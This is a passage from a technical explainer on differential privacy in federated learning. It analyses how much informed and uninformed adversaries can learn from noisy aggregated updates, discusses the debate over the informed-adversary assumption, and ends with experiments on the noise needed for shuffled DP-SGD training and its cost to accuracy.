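The algebra is the same when the "record" is a whole client. S becomes the set of clients in a round, ḡᵢ becomes client i's clipped update, and K becomes the sum of every clipped update except the target's. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) uses this client-level version. Ertan and van Dijk relate their one pass over the data to federated training in which each client contributes one local epoch.

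For a real attacker, though, v is much harder to compute when it is a client's update rather than one record's gradient. A record's gradient at a known model takes a single calculation, but a FedAvg update comes from many steps on small batches in random order, so even someone with a copy of all the client's data could only approximate it. The proof doesn't require the attacker to compute v, because it bounds the leakage for every possible v of length up to C.

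### What ignorance is worth

An eavesdropper can't subtract K exactly, but may have a good idea of what it looks like. Suppose that K is roughly Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, a matrix that gives the variance of K in every direction. Suppose also that the eavesdropper knows m, Σ, the number of clients and the target's update v. Multiplying the average by the number of clients and subtracting m leaves

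x = (v or 0) + (K − m) + noise.

The unknown part of the others' sum, K − m, now acts as a second source of noise. If the two sources are independent, their covariances add, so x has covariance

A = σ²C²I + Σ,

where I is the identity matrix. Its mean is 0 if the target was absent and v if the target was present.

The best test no longer looks straight along v. It gives less weight to directions in which the other clients vary a lot, by computing the number vᵀA⁻¹x. This number has variance vᵀA⁻¹v in both cases. Its mean is 0 without the target and vᵀA⁻¹v with the target. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same choice as before, between N(0, 1) and N(s, 1), but with the strength

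s = √(vᵀ(σ²C²I + Σ)⁻¹v).

The eavesdropper's best advantage is therefore 2Φ(s/2) − 1. If the others' sum doesn't vary, Σ is zero and s becomes ‖v‖/(Cσ), which equals 1/σ for an update of full length. Variation in the others' sum can only lower s, so the eavesdropper never does better than the worst-case adversary.

Azize and Basu (2024) proved a closely related formula for the noisy mean of n records with d attributes each in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*. There, the target replaces a randomly chosen record, so the leakage depends on the target's distance from the average record rather than from zero. Their proof assumes independent attributes and lets n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. Without added noise, s² averages d/n over randomly drawn targets. They ran simulations with 1,000 records of 5,000 yes-or-no attributes, for which a typical target has s² of about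 5. Their formula then gives the adversary an advantage of about 0.74, even though the target is only one of a thousand people in the average.

### An example with two weights

Let C = 1 and suppose the model has two weights. The other clients' sum has variance 1 along the first axis and doesn't vary along the second, so Σ = diag(1, 0). With σ = 0.3, the added noise has variance 0.09 in each direction, so A = diag(1.09, 0.09).

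If the target's update lies along the first axis, s = 1/√1.09 = 0.96. If it lies along the second, s = 1/√0.09 = 3.33, the same strength as the worst-case adversary's. If it lies halfway between the axes, v = (0.71, 0.71) and s = √(0.5/1.09 + 0.5/0.09) = 2.45. The last column of the table gives the attacker's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| σ | Adversary and direction of the target's update | Strength | Best advantage | True positives at 1% false positives |
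|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Eavesdropper, first axis | 0.96 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 0.3 | Eavesdropper, halfway | 2.45 | 0.78 | 55% |
| 0.3 | Eavesdropper, second axis | 3.33 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 0.3 | Worst-case, any direction | 3.33 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 1 | Eavesdropper, first axis | 0.71 | 0.28 | 5% |
| 1 | Eavesdropper, halfway | 0.87 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 1 | Eavesdropper, second axis | 1.00 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 1 | Worst-case, any direction | 1.00 | 0.38 | 9% |

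Knowing the others' sum matters most when the added noise is weak and the target's update resembles everyone else's. On the first axis with σ = 0.3, it raises the advantage from 0.37 to 0.90, and the gap is even wider for an attacker who must keep false accusations rare. With σ = 1, much of the hiding already comes from the added noise, so the same knowledge raises the advantage only from 0.28 to 0.38.

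The result for the halfway case is closer to the result for the second axis than to that for the first. The best test relies mostly on the second weight, because the other clients' contributions mask the target's in the first. A modest component in an unmasked direction is therefore enough to expose a client.

An attacker who knows part of K, the updates of some of the other clients, can subtract those updates, which shrinks Σ to the covariance of the rest. Suppose the other clients contribute equally to the variance of 1 on the first axis, and σ = 0.3. Knowing half of their updates raises the advantage from 0.37 to 0.48, knowing 90% raises it to 0.75, and knowing 99% raises it to 0.89. Most of the increase comes after the first half, so an attacker who knows only a few of the other clients' updates is still much closer to the eavesdropper than to the worst-case adversary.

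Maddock and colleagues show how someone who sees only the noisy sum could aim for the second axis. Their adversary is a rogue client that designs an artificial training example, called a canary. The client uses public data to simulate other clients' updates, then adjusts the canary to make its gradient as close to perpendicular to them as possible, with a length of at least C. If the real updates are also perpendicular to that gradient, they contribute nothing when the attacker measures the sum along it. The attacker then faces the same Gaussian choice as the worst-case adversary, even though it doesn't know K. In realistic federated settings, the per-round ε they measured was still four to five times lower than the proved bound. The canary is the attacker's own data, so the attack measures how much a round can leak but doesn't by itself expose an innocent client.

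### Other clients as the only noise

If other clients' updates act as noise, secure aggregation might seem to give some privacy without added noise. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) took this view and measured leakage by mutual information, the average amount that the sum reveals about one client's data. Its bound on the leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients.

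An average can hide a client who is completely exposed. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) repeats an example with four clients in which three have zeros in the last quarter of their updates and the fourth doesn't, so the server reads that quarter of the fourth client's update directly from the sum. This is the second-axis case with σ = 0, where the strength is infinite and no finite ε holds for any useful δ.

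Zhang and colleagues prove that, for differential privacy without added noise, any gradient a client's data could produce must lie in the span of the gradients already in the sum. Large models rarely meet this condition. For example, a hundred clients with 600 examples each supply at most 60,000 gradients, which can't span the space of a model with a million weights. When the randomness is Gaussian and covers every direction, they obtain a finite ε, determined by the direction with the least variation.

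They also tried to reduce the noise by adding it only in directions where the clients' own updates varied too little. On handwritten digits with 50 clients, this was more accurate than ordinary mini-batch training with noise in every direction, but less accurate than computing gradients on all the data and adding noise in every direction. It also required each client to decompose a large covariance matrix, which they consider impractical.

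Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested how well other clients' updates hide one client's update in practice. Their server sees the exact sum from a single round and must decide which of two known updates the target sent. The formula above gives the strength, with σ = 0 and v replaced by the difference between the two updates.

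They divided each of two datasets evenly among 100 clients, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in a round. One dataset, ADULT, has 30,162 records about people, and the model for it had 210 weights. The other, EMNIST Digits, has 280,000 images of handwritten digits, and its model had 7,850 weights. Each client trained for one epoch from a starting model that the server knew. The attack then went as follows:

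1. The server simulated 25,000 client updates and estimated their mean and covariance.
2. It searched 5,000 possible updates for ADULT, or 1,000 for EMNIST, for the pair that would be easiest to tell apart.
3. In each of 5,000 trials, it compared how likely the observed sum was under each of the two updates, treating the other clients' sum as Gaussian.

On ADULT, the server could keep both error rates at about 0.005, giving it an advantage of about 0.99. The errors were even smaller on EMNIST. Going from 60 to 90 clients helped only marginally. The results were close to the strongest leakage that 5,000 trials could demonstrate, so the true leakage may be higher.

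Ngo and colleagues give a simple reason why large models are hard to hide. Suppose n other clients send independent updates of length at most C. The total variance of their sum, added up over all d directions, is at most nC². At least one direction must therefore have a variance of nC²/d or less. Two opposite updates of length C along that direction lie 2C apart, so the strength for this pair is at least

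2C / √(nC²/d) = 2√(d/n).

With 89 other clients, this gives at least 3.1 for a model with 210 weights and at least 18.8 for one with 7,850. A round would need at least four million clients to bring it down to 1 for a model with a million weights. Splitting the model into smaller pieces and summing each piece separately doesn't help, because the leakage from the pieces adds up.

The same argument works when the server does add noise. For a target that is either present or absent, the strength in the least variable direction is at least

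1 / √(σ² + n/d).

With σ = 7, 6,500 phones and a million weights, σ² is 49 and n/d is 0.0065. If the target's update points in that direction, the phones' variation adds practically nothing to the noise, and the eavesdropper is as strong as the worst-case adversary. At the other extreme, all of the phones' variation could lie along the direction of the target's update. The variance there would be up to 6,500C² from the phones plus 49C² from the noise, and the eavesdropper's strength could drop from 1/7 to about 1/81.

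Real updates fall somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that the gradients of large networks concentrate in a small subspace during training. If a client's update stays inside that subspace, the other clients' updates could mask much of it. They would mask much less of an update from a client with unusual data.

### What the Gaussian model leaves out

The formula for s treats the others' sum as Gaussian, but clipping bounds every update, so the sum is bounded too. With Gaussian noise, any result could have come from either case, whereas with bounded noise, a result outside the range possible in one case must have come from the other. This matters little for typical results when many clients take part. Even for 20 clients with independent, uniformly distributed entries, Ngo and colleagues found that the exact privacy curve was close to the Gaussian one. The approximation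 is harder to trust with five hospitals, but Ngo and colleagues' attack results don't depend on it, because they used the Gaussian model only to design the test and then counted the test's errors on simulated sums of real updates.

The formula also assumes that the eavesdropper knows v exactly. Azize and Basu calculate that when an attacker aims at the wrong target, the attack's strength is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the true target and the assumed one, after rescaling each direction by how much the data vary there. If a similar reduction applied to the worst-case adversary with σ = 0.3, an error of 60 degrees would halve the strength and cut the advantage from 0.90 to about 0.60. This could considerably hinder an attacker who has to predict the outcome of hundreds of local steps. Ngo and colleagues' server doesn't have this problem because it knows both candidate updates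 and only has to choose between them. It also gets the most distinguishable pair it could find, so the error rates for two ordinary updates would be higher.

Treating clients' updates as independent is another simplification. If the other clients' updates rise and fall together for a reason the attacker can't observe, their sum varies more than the sum of independent updates would and may hide the target better. Ngo and colleagues' first-round test is therefore not always a best case for privacy, contrary to their argument that dependence between clients can only help the attacker.

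The formula covers one round. Each further round with fresh noise gives the worst-case adversary more evidence, and T rounds with the same full-length signal give a strength of √T/σ. With σ = 1, the advantage rises from 0.38 after one round to 0.84 after eight. How much the eavesdropper gains from more rounds depends on whether the other clients' contributions also change. If the same hospitals send nearly the same updates every time, averaging over many rounds removes the added noise but not the unknown K, so the strength levels off.

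But if the target misses one of those rounds, and the eavesdropper knows who took part, it can subtract that round's sum from another's. The other hospitals' contributions then cancel almost as completely as they do for the worst-case adversary. This leaves v plus two draws of noise, with a strength of 1/(√2σ). In the first-axis example with σ = 0.3, this would raise the eavesdropper's advantage from 0.37 to at least 0.76, even though it never learns what any other hospital sent.

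## Why does differential privacy allow the adversary so much knowledge?

A missed round is only one way for an eavesdropper to learn nearly as much as the worst-case adversary knows, and a system's designers can't foresee all the others. With differential privacy, they don't have to, because its bound holds whatever the adversary knows, even if that is everyone's data except one person's.

### The origin of the informed adversary

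Between 2003 and 2005, researchers studying noisy answers to database queries proved their methods private against an adversary who knew every row of the database except one. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues took the term "informed adversary" from one of those papers when they introduced differential privacy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). In their general version, the informed adversary knows all but k of the n records. The worst-case adversary for noisy sums needs slightly less information, only the total K of the other contributions.

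The definition of differential privacy doesn't mention an adversary, but Dwork and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a limit on what an adversary who knows every record but one can learn about the missing record. Seeing the output changes the probability the adversary assigns to any statement about that record by a factor of at most e^ε. For example, if the missing record is Alice's, ε = 0.1, and the adversary initially gave her a 20% chance of having a disease, its estimate after seeing the output will be between about 18% and 22%.

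They preferred the new formulation partly because the old one needed an extra explanation. A database might show that smokers tend to get heart disease, and anyone who knew that Alice smoked would then think she was at higher risk. In earlier papers, this didn't count as a privacy violation because the adversary was assumed to know the other records already and could have found the pattern in them. The new formulation doesn't need this explanation and covers, in their words, an adversary "with any amount of prior knowledge".

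### Assumption or bound?

Researchers have since disagreed about what the definition assumes. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) collects examples from both sides. Some researchers, including Cuff and Yu in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016), hold that the definition implicitly assumes an adversary who knows all records but one. Its inventors hold that it makes no such assumption. Both sides accept the same theorems but compare different things.

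Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, compare what the adversary believes after seeing an output t with what it would have believed if the algorithm M had not used Alice's data. Let b(x) be the adversary's prior belief that the database is x, and let x′ be the same database with a default value in place of Alice's record. Bayes' rule gives

belief with Alice's data = b(x) Pr[M(x) = t] / Σ_z b(z) Pr[M(z) = t]

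belief without Alice's data = b(x) Pr[M(x′) = t] / Σ_z b(z) Pr[M(z′) = t].

With δ = 0, differential privacy keeps Pr[M(x) = t] and Pr[M(x′) = t] within a factor of e^ε of each other for every x. The numerators of the two beliefs therefore differ by at most that factor, as do the denominators, so the beliefs differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε). This bound holds for any prior b, from complete ignorance to knowledge of every other record.

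The same factor limits how much Alice's data can change the odds of any claim about her. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.22. At ε = 1 it is about 7.4, so an adversary who would have given a claim a 27% chance without her data could give it at most 73% with her data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove a similar result for δ > 0 if δ is smaller than about ε²/n. With ε = 1 and n = one million people, that limit is about one in a million, and the Gboard models' δ of 10⁻¹⁰ is well below it.

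A stronger guarantee would limit how much the release changes the adversary's beliefs. No useful release can satisfy that for every prior. Kasiviswanathan and Smith imagine a health insurer that learns from a clinical study how smoking relates to lung disease. The insurer then raises Alice's premium because she smokes, whether or not she took part in the study.

Tschantz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through cause and effect. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both answer a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada's genes were different, Byron's might be too, so two records could change and the probability of an output could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). If Ada only gave a different answer, Byron's record would stay the same and the limit would be e^ε. They write this as

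Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)],

where D is one person's record, O is the output, and do(D = d) means that someone sets the record to d and leaves all the others alone. They prove that differential privacy is equivalent to this inequality holding for every population, however people's data are related. If "do" gives way to ordinary conditioning on D = d, the inequality can fail, because finding out that Ada's record is positive also makes Byron's more likely to be positive.

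The table lists what differential privacy guarantees when δ = 0.

| Comparison | Largest factor | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an output when only Alice's record changes | e^ε | None |
| Adversary's belief with and without Alice's data | e^(2ε) | None |
| Adversary's belief about Alice before and after the release | e^ε | The adversary knows all the other records, or the records are independent |

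So the definition doesn't assume an informed adversary. Cuff and Yu's reading is still a useful warning, since people tend to take ε as a limit on what anyone could learn about them, which is correct only under the condition in the last row.

### Two harmless sums that expose Alice

One practical reason not to rely on the adversary's ignorance is that the system's own releases can reveal what the adversary didn't know. Suppose 100 clients each compute one gradient for a model with a single weight, and the server obtains their exact sum, 12.4, through secure aggregation. Alice's contribution is 0.7. The other 99 contributions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so their total has a standard deviation of about 5. Someone who sees only the sum therefore learns very little about Alice.

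The server then repeats the round from the same model. Alice's phone has gone offline, the other 99 clients send the same gradients as before, and the sum is 11.7. This sum contains nothing from Alice and is harmless to her on its own, but subtracting it from the first sum, 12.4, gives 0.7, which is exactly her update.

The second sum is K, which the worst-case adversary is assumed to know. A rule that allowed only sums over at least 50 clients would have permitted both releases. An argument that Alice was safe because nobody knew K would have been sound after the first round but not after the second.

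Noise calibrated to the worst case prevents this. A noisy first sum limits even an adversary who knows K to a strength of 1/σ, and a sum without Alice can reveal at most K. So with σ = 7, the adversary's advantage stays below 0.06 whether the second sum is noisy, exact or never released.

### Guarantees that have to last

The adversary can also gain knowledge from outside the system. A hospital may publish its own statistics, and a breach in five years may expose data that are secret today. Nobody can take back a model once other people have copies, so an assumption about what adversaries know would have to stay true indefinitely. In the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) point out that differential privacy makes sense regardless of what the adversary knows now or will know later.

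The guarantee must also hold whatever the adversary does with the output. Suppose the adversary applies a computation g to the output of M. For any set S of results, the outputs that g maps into S also form a set, and the definition already covers that set. The result of g therefore has the same ε as M. (If g makes random choices, the argument works for each choice and so also on average.) Tests against particular attacks can't provide this property, which is called post-processing. Noise of 0.00001 defeated *DAGER* but hardly affected a later attack, whereas a proved ε would apply to both and to attacks not yet invented.

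Finally, privacy losses have to add up predictably, because training releases something in every round. If two algorithms have privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ and use independent noise, Alice's data can change the probability of any pair of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε₁ · e^ε₂, so the total privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that treat some of the same patients and publish results separately. If each uses an ε-differentially private algorithm, the combined results are 2ε-differentially private for the shared patients, even though the hospitals never coordinated.

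This rule, called composition, still holds when later steps depend on earlier outputs. That matters in federated learning because Alice's update in the first round changes the model, which changes what the other clients send in the second. Her update affects theirs only through the first round's noisy aggregate, which the adversary has already seen. Given that aggregate, the other clients send the same second-round updates whether or not she took part in the first round, so the second round's bound still applies.

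A guarantee that relied on the adversary's ignorance would be harder to compose across training rounds than differential privacy. The adversary learns something about the other clients from each release, so an assumption about what it doesn't know could hold in the first round but fail by the tenth.

### Every dataset, every target and every prior

This generality makes the bound more pessimistic than most real situations require. A single ε has to cover the worst combination of the other clients' data, the target's data and the adversary's prior knowledge, and in a real attack all three are usually less favorable to the adversary.

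For example, clipping leaves updates shorter than C unchanged, but the noise has to hide an update of full length C. With σ = 1, the worst-case adversary's best advantage in one round is 0.38 against a full-length update, 0.20 against one half as long and 0.04 against one a tenth as long. The proof uses the full-length figure for every client and leaves out any masking by the other clients.

Averaging over clients would give smaller numbers, but an average can conceal serious harm to a few people. Dwork and colleagues consider an algorithm that publishes each person's record in full with a small probability. With 1,000 people and a probability of 0.1%, each release exposes one person on average, even though any particular person is very unlikely to be exposed. They reject this as a "lottery" that sacrifices a few individuals. When δ = 0, no finite ε permits this algorithm, because it could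 never publish a person's record if they weren't in the database. A δ of 0.001 would permit it, which is why δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

### What the proof adds to the definition

Some of the pessimism comes from how researchers prove the bound, and some comes from the definition itself. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum. The definition requires a guarantee for every dataset, including pathological ones. Relaxing that requirement, for example by limiting the adversary's knowledge, results in a different definition.

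The proof assumes the adversary has two further powers that the definition doesn't require. One is access to the model after every training step. Researchers could add up the privacy losses from individual steps, but in 2021 they knew how to bound the leakage from the final model directly only for simpler, convex models, not for deep networks in general. The other is direct control over gradients, which the algorithm normally computes from the training examples people supply. If a proof could exclude these powers, and they turned out to matter, it might establish a smaller ε for the same algorithm with the same noise.

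An adversary who can see intermediate models or choose gradients is more realistic in federated learning than in ordinary training. The server has every intermediate model, and Nasr and colleagues note that participants control the gradients they send.

The worst-case adversary's knowledge of K depends on the proof as well as the definition. The definition allows the adversary to know the other clients' data, and the proof also gives it the model at the start of each round. If the adversary also knows which clients took part and what random choices they made, it can work out their updates and add them up. An adversary with the same data but only the final model couldn't do this, because the updates depend on intermediate weights it never saw.

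### When one person's data reveal another's

If people's data are related, an adversary who knows less can learn more from a release than the informed adversary does. Suppose ten relatives each have a phone in the same training round, and either all or none of them have a hereditary condition. Each phone sends an update of length C in the same direction if they have it, and zero if they don't.

The informed adversary knows the other nine relatives' data, so it can already tell whether Alice has the condition and learns nothing new about this from the release. A second adversary knows the data of everyone outside the family but none of the ten relatives' data. It has to distinguish a sum shifted by 10C from an unshifted one, and this shift is 10/σ standard deviations of the noise, compared with 1/σ for a single client. With σ = 7, its best advantage is 0.52, whereas the bound for a single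 client is below 0.06.

This is compatible with the result that an eavesdropper never does better than the worst-case adversary. That result concerns whether Alice's update is in the sum, and it assumes that the answer doesn't affect the other clients' updates. Here the adversary wants to know a fact about Alice that also affects nine other updates.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that privacy should hide all the evidence of a person's participation, and that a single record contains all of it only when records are independent. In one of their examples, which Tschantz and colleagues retell, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then become friends. Deleting Bob's record would leave that friendship in the data.

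Yang and colleagues responded in 2015 with Bayesian differential privacy. As *Adaptive Statistical Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) sets it out, the adversary knows the records in some set S and attacks record i. The requirement is that

Pr[M = t | xᵢ, x_S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M = t | xᵢ′, x_S]

for every record i, every set S and all possible values of these records. The probabilities average over the records that the adversary doesn't know. This covers every level of knowledge, including adversaries who know none of the other records, but Cuff and Yu note that it requires an assumed probability distribution for the data. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved that their condition is strictly stronger than differential privacy in general and follows from it when records are independent.

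*Optimal Local Bayesian Differential Privacy over Markov Chains* (2022) gives an example in which Alice's phone records her location at regular intervals. If each location counts as a separate record, differential privacy limits what an adversary can learn about one location only when the adversary already knows all the others. Alice presumably also wants protection from adversaries who know much less. Client-level protection largely solves this problem because it treats all her locations as one contribution, but it doesn't help with the ten relatives, who are separate clients.

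*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) also argues that a differentially private algorithm can leak a lot about individual entries when they are correlated. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) describes the original guarantee as meaningful only for independent records. That is too strong, because differential privacy limits how much Alice's own record can change the output, however the records are correlated.

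Defenders of the original definition reply that the adversary has made an inference about a population, and that this inference depended little on Alice's participation. The example of the ten relatives partly supports them. If Alice had stayed out, the other nine phones would still have given the adversary an advantage of 0.48, compared with 0.52 when she takes part. To protect her secret, she would have to persuade her relatives to stay out too. Tschantz and colleagues report that Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes secrets *from* you, which you hand over, from secrets *about* you, which others may infer. He argues that preventing all such inferences would also prevent scientific progress.

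This reply is convincing for smoking and lung disease, where the pattern is useful to everyone and doesn't depend on any one family. It is less convincing for ten relatives, because a group that small is hardly a population. It fails when one person owns two phones that take part as separate clients, because both sets of data come from that person.

### Protecting k linked clients

Differential privacy does give some protection to groups. To compare a database that includes k clients' real data with one that doesn't, change one client at a time. Each of the k steps changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, so together they change it by at most e^(kε). If δ is above zero, it grows to

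δ (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

If the guarantee for one client has ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee for a household of four has a factor of about 55 and a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. For ten relatives, the factor is about 22,000, which is practically no guarantee. The bound also limits what an adversary can learn about Alice through her relatives. If her data are related to those of k − 1 other clients and independent of everyone else's, no release can reveal more about her than kε allows.

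A group of k clients can shift the sum by at most kC, so the group needs k times as much Gaussian noise to get the same protection as one client. For a household of four in the British English Gboard model, σ would have to increase from 7 to 28. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* reports that some earlier methods for correlated data set their noise to meet this kind of group requirement.

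This approach can't extend to everyone. Dwork and colleagues show that if ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of records, even two completely different databases produce nearly the same outputs, so no statistic is useful. A designer might accept enough noise to protect a person with two phones or a household of four. But enough noise to hide what all 6,500 phones in a round have in common would also hide the patterns the keyboard model is supposed to learn.

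## How much noise does the worst-case adversary demand?

Noise is supposed to hide any single contribution, though it can't hide what thousands of phones have in common. The earlier calculation of the worst-case adversary's strength assumed that the adversary knows which round used the target's data. Training software usually shuffles the data first, so the adversary may have to search many rounds for one faint signal. This uncertainty could replace some of the noise, and Ertan and van Dijk proved a limit on how much noise it can replace.

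The analysis covers one pass over a dataset. The software shuffles the records, splits them into M equal batches and uses one batch per round, so the target's record appears in exactly one of the M rounds, and each round is equally likely. The same is true of a federated client that joins exactly one of M rounds, chosen at random.

### Noise or exposure

The theorem measures exposure by the separation κ, the greatest distance between the adversary's trade-off curve and the line of pure guessing. The adversary's best advantage is √2·κ, as explained earlier.

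For a target whose gradient has the full length C, at least one of these two statements must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Multiplying the second line by √2 turns it into an advantage of at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). (The proof also produces a small correction factor, which the statement leaves out and which is negligible for a few hundred rounds.)

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images. With batches of 128, one pass takes 390 rounds, so the noise threshold is 1/√(2 ln 390), or about 0.29. Training with less noise leaves the worst-case adversary an advantage of at least ½(1 − 0.115), or about 0.44, which is slightly more than the 0.38 that Dong and colleagues' "borderline" strength of 1 would give.

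More data lowers the threshold only slowly, because squaring the number of rounds divides the threshold by just √2. With batches of 256, Ertan and van Dijk calculate a threshold of about 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images.

### The largest of M numbers

The adversary subtracts everyone else's contribution and measures what remains along the target's gradient, which gives one number for each of the M rounds. If the target is absent, all M numbers are standard normal draws. If the target is present, one of them has mean 1/σ instead of 0, and the adversary doesn't know which.

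The best test would average the likelihood ratio over all M possible positions, but its error rates are hard to write down. Ertan and van Dijk use a simpler test that answers "present" if the largest of the M numbers exceeds a threshold t. The best test must do at least as well. The simple test has these error rates:

- false positives: 1 − Φ(t)^M, because all M ordinary draws must stay below t to avoid one
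- false negatives: Φ(t − 1/σ) · Φ(t)^(M−1), because the shifted number and the M − 1 others must all stay below t.

Let t = 1/σ. The shifted number exceeds t half the time, so the false negative rate is at most one half. The false positive rate is at most M times the chance that a single ordinary draw exceeds t. For a normal draw, that chance is at most e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). At the noise threshold, t = √(2 ln M), so e^(−t²/2) = 1/M. The factors of M cancel, leaving a false positive rate of at most 1/√(4π ln M). Combining the two error rates gives the theorem's bound, and less noise only helps the adversary.

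With 390 rounds, t is 3.45. The largest of 390 ordinary draws is typically about 3 and exceeds 3.45 in about 10% of runs. When the target is present, the test misses it about 45% of the time. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives an advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.92 for an adversary who knew the right round. Shuffling therefore helps considerably, but only while the shifted number doesn't stand out from the largest of the others. That largest value grows roughly like √(2 ln M), which is why the threshold contains a logarithm.

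A version of the theorem also covers Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each round independently with probability 1/M. The target is then never sampled with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37%, which leaves nothing to detect. Sampling it more than once only helps the adversary. The noise threshold stays the same, but the guaranteed advantage is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, which lowers it from 0.44 to 0.28 for 390 rounds.

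### Why the same noise gives an ε of 1 or 19.5

Ertan and van Dijk convert the advantage into a minimum ε with the formula

ε ≥ ln((1 + √2κ − 2δ)/(1 − √2κ)).

For 390 rounds, this gives about 0.95. The theorem never guarantees an advantage above one half, so the formula can't give more than ln 3, or about 1.1, for any number of rounds. Taken alone, this conclusion is mild, since the strongest guarantee among the Gboard models was an ε of about 1.

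They then ran a privacy accountant, a program that computes ε from the noise, the number of rounds and δ. At the threshold for CIFAR-10, with δ = 1/50,000, it gave an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass, 103.7 after ten and 219.2 after 25.

Most of the difference between 0.95 and 19.5 comes from rare outputs. An advantage depends on how often the adversary is right overall, whereas ε with a tiny δ must cover nearly every output, including very revealing ones. When the target is present and the adversary knows the round, the log-likelihood ratio averages about 6, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. With δ = 1/50,000, ε must reach roughly four standard deviations above the average, which is close to 20. An adversary who doesn't know the round must divide the likelihood ratio by roughly 390, which subtracts about 6 from its logarithm. In the setting of the theorem's proof, ε would therefore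 be about 13.5.

The remaining 6 comes from datasets in which the other records help reveal the target's round. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes one. Every other record contributes −1, and the target contributes +1 if it is real and 0 if it is a ghost. A batch of 128 adds up to −128 without the target's slot, and to −126 or −127 with it. The difference points the adversary to the right round whether the target is real or a ghost. Ertan and van Dijk's proof does not use such clues, although their adversary knows the batch sizes and the sum of the other gradients. Their bound remains valid, because ignoring clues can only make the adversary weaker.

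The accountant comes from *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which extended this example to several passes. For comparison, the paper also covers the case in which everyone knows which batch holds the target, where E passes are equivalent to one round with noise σ/√E. That case gives an upper limit on ε for shuffled training. At the CIFAR-10 threshold the two results agree to within 0.01, so shuffling gives almost no protection against the worst dataset at this noise level. After 25 passes, the adversary's strength is 5/0.29, or about 17, and the average log-likelihood ratio is about 149, so even a typical output identifies the target with near certainty.

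### What the noise does to accuracy

To measure the accuracy lost to noise at the threshold, Ertan and van Dijk trained image and text classifiers from scratch for 1, 10 or 25 passes. For each number of passes, they tuned the learning rate and other optimiser settings without noise, then used them for private training. They chose the clipping bound separately and set σ to the threshold. The table shows test accuracy in per cent with shuffled batches, first without clipping or noise and then with both. The CIFAR-10 model is ResNet-18, a standard image network. AG News is a set of 120,000 news articles sorted into four topics, and its model is a Transformer with about 136 million weights.

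| Dataset | Batch size | σ | 1 pass | 10 passes | 25 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.29 | 48.0 → 38.0 | 80.1 → 40.4 | 82.2 → 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.33 | 39.9 → 35.3 | 70.5 → 59.8 | 79.5 → 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.36 | 29.5 → 28.6 | 60.4 → 56.7 | 77.9 → 67.0 |
| AG News | 128 | 0.27 | 86.8 → 74.7 | 90.7 → 53.9 | 91.4 → 82.6 |
| AG News | 256 | 0.29 | 86.8 → 76.1 | 91.0 → 27.1 | 90.8 → 76.3 |
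| AG News | 512 | 0.30 | 84.8 → 76.6 | 89.1 → 84.1 | 90.2 → 82.7 |

After 25 passes over CIFAR-10 in small batches of 128, noise cut accuracy by almost 39 percentage points, to 43.4%. Accuracy with noise was similar under Poisson sampling, at 45.7%.

Ertan and van Dijk conclude that the noise limits accuracy however long the model trains, but their own results are less clear-cut. On AG News with batches of 128, accuracy with noise fell from 74.7% after one pass to 53.9% after ten, then rose to 82.6% after 25. With batches of 256, it dropped to 27.1% after ten passes, barely better than picking one of four topics at random, then recovered to 76.3%. A smaller Transformer, trained for 25 passes in batches of 1,024, was slightly more accurate with noise (87.8%) than without (87.5%).

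Tuning is a more likely cause of these swings than a fixed ceiling, which wouldn't produce them. Each number of passes is a separate run with its own settings, and a learning rate that works well without noise can make noisy training unstable. Tuning the optimiser with the noise switched on would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy, so these figures overstate the unavoidable loss of accuracy from the noise.

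### Larger batches

The accuracy losses also depend heavily on batch size, because the noise is added once to the sum of the gradients, however many there are. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the noise vector at the threshold is about 970C long with a batch of 128, while the 128 clipped gradients can add up to at most 128C. With a batch of 1,024, the noise vector is about 1,200C long and the sum can reach 1,024C.

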